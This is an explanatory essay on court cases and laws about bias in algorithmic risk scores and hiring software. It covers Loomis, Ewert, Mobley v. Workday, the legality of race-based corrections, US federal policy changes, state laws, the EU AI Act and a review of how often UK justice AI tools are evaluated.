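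The ruling set limits on the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report containing the scores must warn them that:

- the company keeps the weights secret
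- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its developers intended it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing

These limits are hard to reconcile with what happened to Loomis. The trial judge cited the COMPAS score as a reason for ruling out probation, which looks like using it to decide whether to imprison him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence partly because the judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. A score that only confirms what a judge has already decided can't make judges more consistent with one another.

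The warning about minority offenders could even make judges less consistent, because it includes neither the size of the problem nor guidance on how to handle it. One judge may ignore it, while another may mentally lower Black defendants' scores and so treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, leaving the ruling in place.

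### Ewert and the duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. The prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

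Good overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose that a tool classifies 75 percent of non-Indigenous prisoners correctly but only 55 percent of Indigenous prisoners, who make up a tenth of the people tested. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 55 = 73 percent, so a study that reports only this figure will not reveal the gap between the two groups.

Ewert had little direct evidence that the tools were biased. He argued instead, as Matychuk explains in a commentary on the case, that legitimate concerns about bias obliged the prison service to do the research. The service had already had years to do it. According to the Yellowhead Institute (2018), an Indigenous-led research centre, the service closed his complaint in 2005 and told him it would review its tools. Courts relied on that review when they dismissed an earlier case of his, but the service never completed the research.

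In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two in Ewert's favour. A federal statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate, and the majority held that this duty covers test results. The service had known about concerns with the tests for years and could have investigated them, but it kept using the tests. The majority also rejected the idea behind the defence of uniform application, writing that the assumption that offenders can be "treated fairly by being treated the same way must be abandoned".

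Two judges thought the statute was about keeping accurate records. On their reading, the service had to record Ewert's test scores correctly but did not have to prove the tests were valid.

Ewert lost his claim under the equality section of Canada's constitution because the trial evidence did not show that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher conditions for them. The tools might have overestimated their risk, underestimated it or been equally accurate for everyone, but nobody had checked. He won because the statute made the prison service responsible for checking. If he had had only the equality claim, the service would have benefited from its failure to do the research.

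Ewert's victory did not change any decision about him. He would still have to challenge each one separately, according to *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a plain-language summary by the court's staff.

England's Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2020, in a case about face recognition. It held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because the force never satisfied itself that its software was free of racial or sex bias. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The police had accepted the manufacturer's assurances without being able to test them, partly because the training data was a trade secret.

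### Mobley and hiring software

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system without success. He sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions, but in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a federal court in California let part of the case continue. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that Judge Rita Lin held Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed over to its software their "traditional function of rejecting candidates". She said the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 would not be an agent, because the employer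 had not delegated any part of hiring to it (JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024)). The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, so the case now depends on disparate impact.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join together in a single age discrimination claim. She wrote that whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact is a question that "cuts across the proposed collective" regardless of how much weight each employer gives the recommendations (MLex). Uniformity helped the applicants because when one model screens everyone, thousands of people can challenge the same rule in one case. By contrast, in 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion.

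Several rulings in 2026 affected what the applicants can argue and prove. Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that position, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let the company appeal before the case is over. She also allowed the claims under California law to proceed. But Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. A company can therefore test its model under its lawyers' direction and keep the results from the people suing it. This protection may encourage companies to run such tests, but it leaves applicants to prove a disparity without the results.

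Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider group claims that could include millions of applicants. Workday said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the 15,000. It also said that the case concerns three features that two companies built on different data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them for itself. If that is right, the court may have many rules to examine instead of one.

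Workday also points out, less persuasively, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. At any employer, most applications fail, so individual accounts would look alike even if the features did a lot of harm. If employers without the features accepted 10 percent of older applicants and employers with them accepted 5 percent, the features would have halved older applicants' chances, but at least nine out of ten in each group would still report rejection or silence.

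The applicants' evidence also has a serious gap. Their expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Using race to repair a model

If a model unfairly harms one racial group, some of the repairs tested on New York bail data require the court to enter a defendant's race. Suppose the court detains everyone who scores above 40 and subtracts 1.9 points from Black defendants' scores, and that a white defendant and a Black defendant have identical files and original scores of 41. Jailing the white defendant while releasing the Black defendant, whose score drops to 39.1, looks like disparate treatment.

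The leading case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenants' exam, 58 percent of white candidates and 32 percent of Black candidates passed. The Black pass rate was about 54 percent of the white one, well below the 80 percent that federal agencies used as a rough threshold for disparate impact. The city feared that Black candidates would sue and discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well sued instead, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case if it had kept them.

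Opponents of race-based repair can also cite other law. In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race, the same year it wrote disparate impact into the statute. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. A government that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which would be difficult if the size of the correction were uncertain. One of the New York estimates doubled when the researchers chose a different curve, and a court that subtracted the larger figure when the smaller one was right would disadvantage white defendants.

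Supporters reply that leaving race out does not make a model neutral, because proxies for race and unequal police records still affect its scores. They argue that the correction removes an error rather than granting a preference, so the white defendant in the example loses only an advantage that came from a distorted comparison.

Supporters have a stronger legal case when developers use race only to design the model. The majority in *Ricci* said that before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give all races a fair opportunity. Yang and Dobbie's repairs fit that description fairly well, since they use race only when fitting the weights. In 2023 a federal appeals court also upheld a new admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school. Officials had wanted a more diverse intake, but the policy did not consider an applicant's race. The Supreme Court declined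 to review that decision, over the objection of two justices.

Opponents would respond that choosing weights for their racial effect is still a decision based on race. No US court appears to have settled the question for a risk score, but a correction made through the weights seems much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that changes individual scores. The New York method, which chooses weights to eliminate the whole racial gap, would be harder to defend than Yang and Dobbie's because it requires more deliberate attention to racial results.

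In *Loomis*, the court accepted a tool that used sex as a factor, partly because this made its scores more accurate. The same reasoning would probably fail for race, since US courts review racial classifications more strictly. Canada's constitution is more permissive and expressly allows programs meant to help disadvantaged groups.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission had supported Mobley earlier in his case and cited its guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted.

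The order's main argument is that disparate impact forces employers to consider race. A company that can be sued whenever its results are unequal has a reason to balance them by race, and that would be disparate treatment. New Haven's decision to discard its exam results gives this argument some support. The argument against the order is that models often harm a group without anyone intending it. If only intentional discrimination were illegal, a developer who never checked the results would face less legal risk than one who did.

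An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers and job applicants can still sue for disparate impact themselves, as the Workday case shows. The retreat affects courts and police forces more. Many receive federal money, and Justice Department regulations used to prohibit recipients from using methods with an unjustified racial impact. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce such regulations, which left enforcement to the government. In December 2025 the department removed the disparate impact provisions. A defendant who thinks a court's risk tool has an unjustified racial impact now has few federal options beyond trying to prove intentional discrimination.

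### What state law still offers

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 was a direct response to *McCleskey*. It lets defendants challenge a conviction or sentence without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. They can succeed, for example, by showing that people of the defendant's race get longer sentences in the county of conviction than similar people of other races convicted of the same offence. Defendants can present statistics as evidence, and the prosecution can answer with race-neutral reasons for the difference.

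If a prosecutor argues that a longer criminal history explains a longer sentence, the Act also requires the judge to consider any defence evidence that racial profiling or biased policing affected that history. A model trained on the record would normally count each conviction without adjusting for such bias.

The Act does not mention algorithms, so a defendant would have to challenge the sentences a tool influenced rather than the tool itself. That requires good county data and enough similar cases. In a small county, a real difference could easily be impossible to distinguish from chance.

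Other state laws regulate the tools directly. Since 2019, Idaho has required pretrial risk tools to be transparent and has barred their makers from withholding information from a defendant as a trade secret. Loomis would have had a much better chance of examining his score under such a law. California requires agencies that use pretrial risk tools to validate them at least every three years, which is close to what Ewert wanted from the Canadian prison service.

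*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

### The EU AI Act

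The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules before anyone has proved harm. It classifies AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Tools for purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, are generally outside this category.

The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. It must also test the system's accuracy, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. A public body that uses the system must assign trained staff to supervise it and assess its likely effect on fundamental rights. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

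The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. This removes one obstacle to finding out whether a correction is needed, though not every correction will be lawful. At St George's and in the Workday case, missing information about applicants made discrimination harder to measure.

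Since 2 February 2025, a separate ban has prohibited AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity, so it might not cover a score that relies mainly on a criminal record.

The Act originally scheduled the duties for high-risk court systems to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

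### How much anyone checks

Holli Sargeant, a legal scholar at Cambridge, reviewed evidence about AI in British administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) identified 45 tools in use or development. Only seven had a public evaluation. Another had an evaluation in progress, and she found none for the remaining 37. Of the 45 tools, 27 were already live, and 22 of those had no public evaluation.

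| Evaluation status | Tools |
|---|---|
| Government evaluation | 3 |
| Academic evaluation | 3 |
| Evaluation paid for by the vendor | 1 |
| Evaluation in progress | 1 |
| No public evaluation found | 37 |

Some organisations may have tested their tools without publishing the results. Most of the tools are also less dangerous than a sentencing model. Courts use theirs for tasks such as transcription, scheduling and searching documents, and the public-facing tools mainly offer information. But an error in a transcript can still affect a case, and Sargeant notes that speech recognition may be less reliable for some accents and dialects.

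Existing research is rarely about discrimination. Of the 48 British studies she reviewed, 31 were mainly about efficiency and effectiveness, and only six mainly about effects on individuals or groups. None measured how the effects of an AI-assisted process in the justice system differed between groups. Someone bringing an equality claim like Ewert's would therefore have little British evidence to use.

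One difficulty is that court records seldom contain a correct answer to compare a tool with. Sargeant points out that systematic bias between groups can be hard to distinguish from valid legal reasoning, and that many people with legal problems never reach a court and so do not appear in the data.

Both *Loomis* and the AI Act rely on human oversight as a safeguard, but it is largely untested. Developers said that a person reviews the output of 17 of the 45 tools and that nobody does for 10. They did not make clear whether anyone reviews the output of the remaining 18. No British evaluation in the review examined whether human oversight works in practice. In Kentucky, judges' overrides widened the racial gap, which suggests that oversight needs testing as much as the software does.
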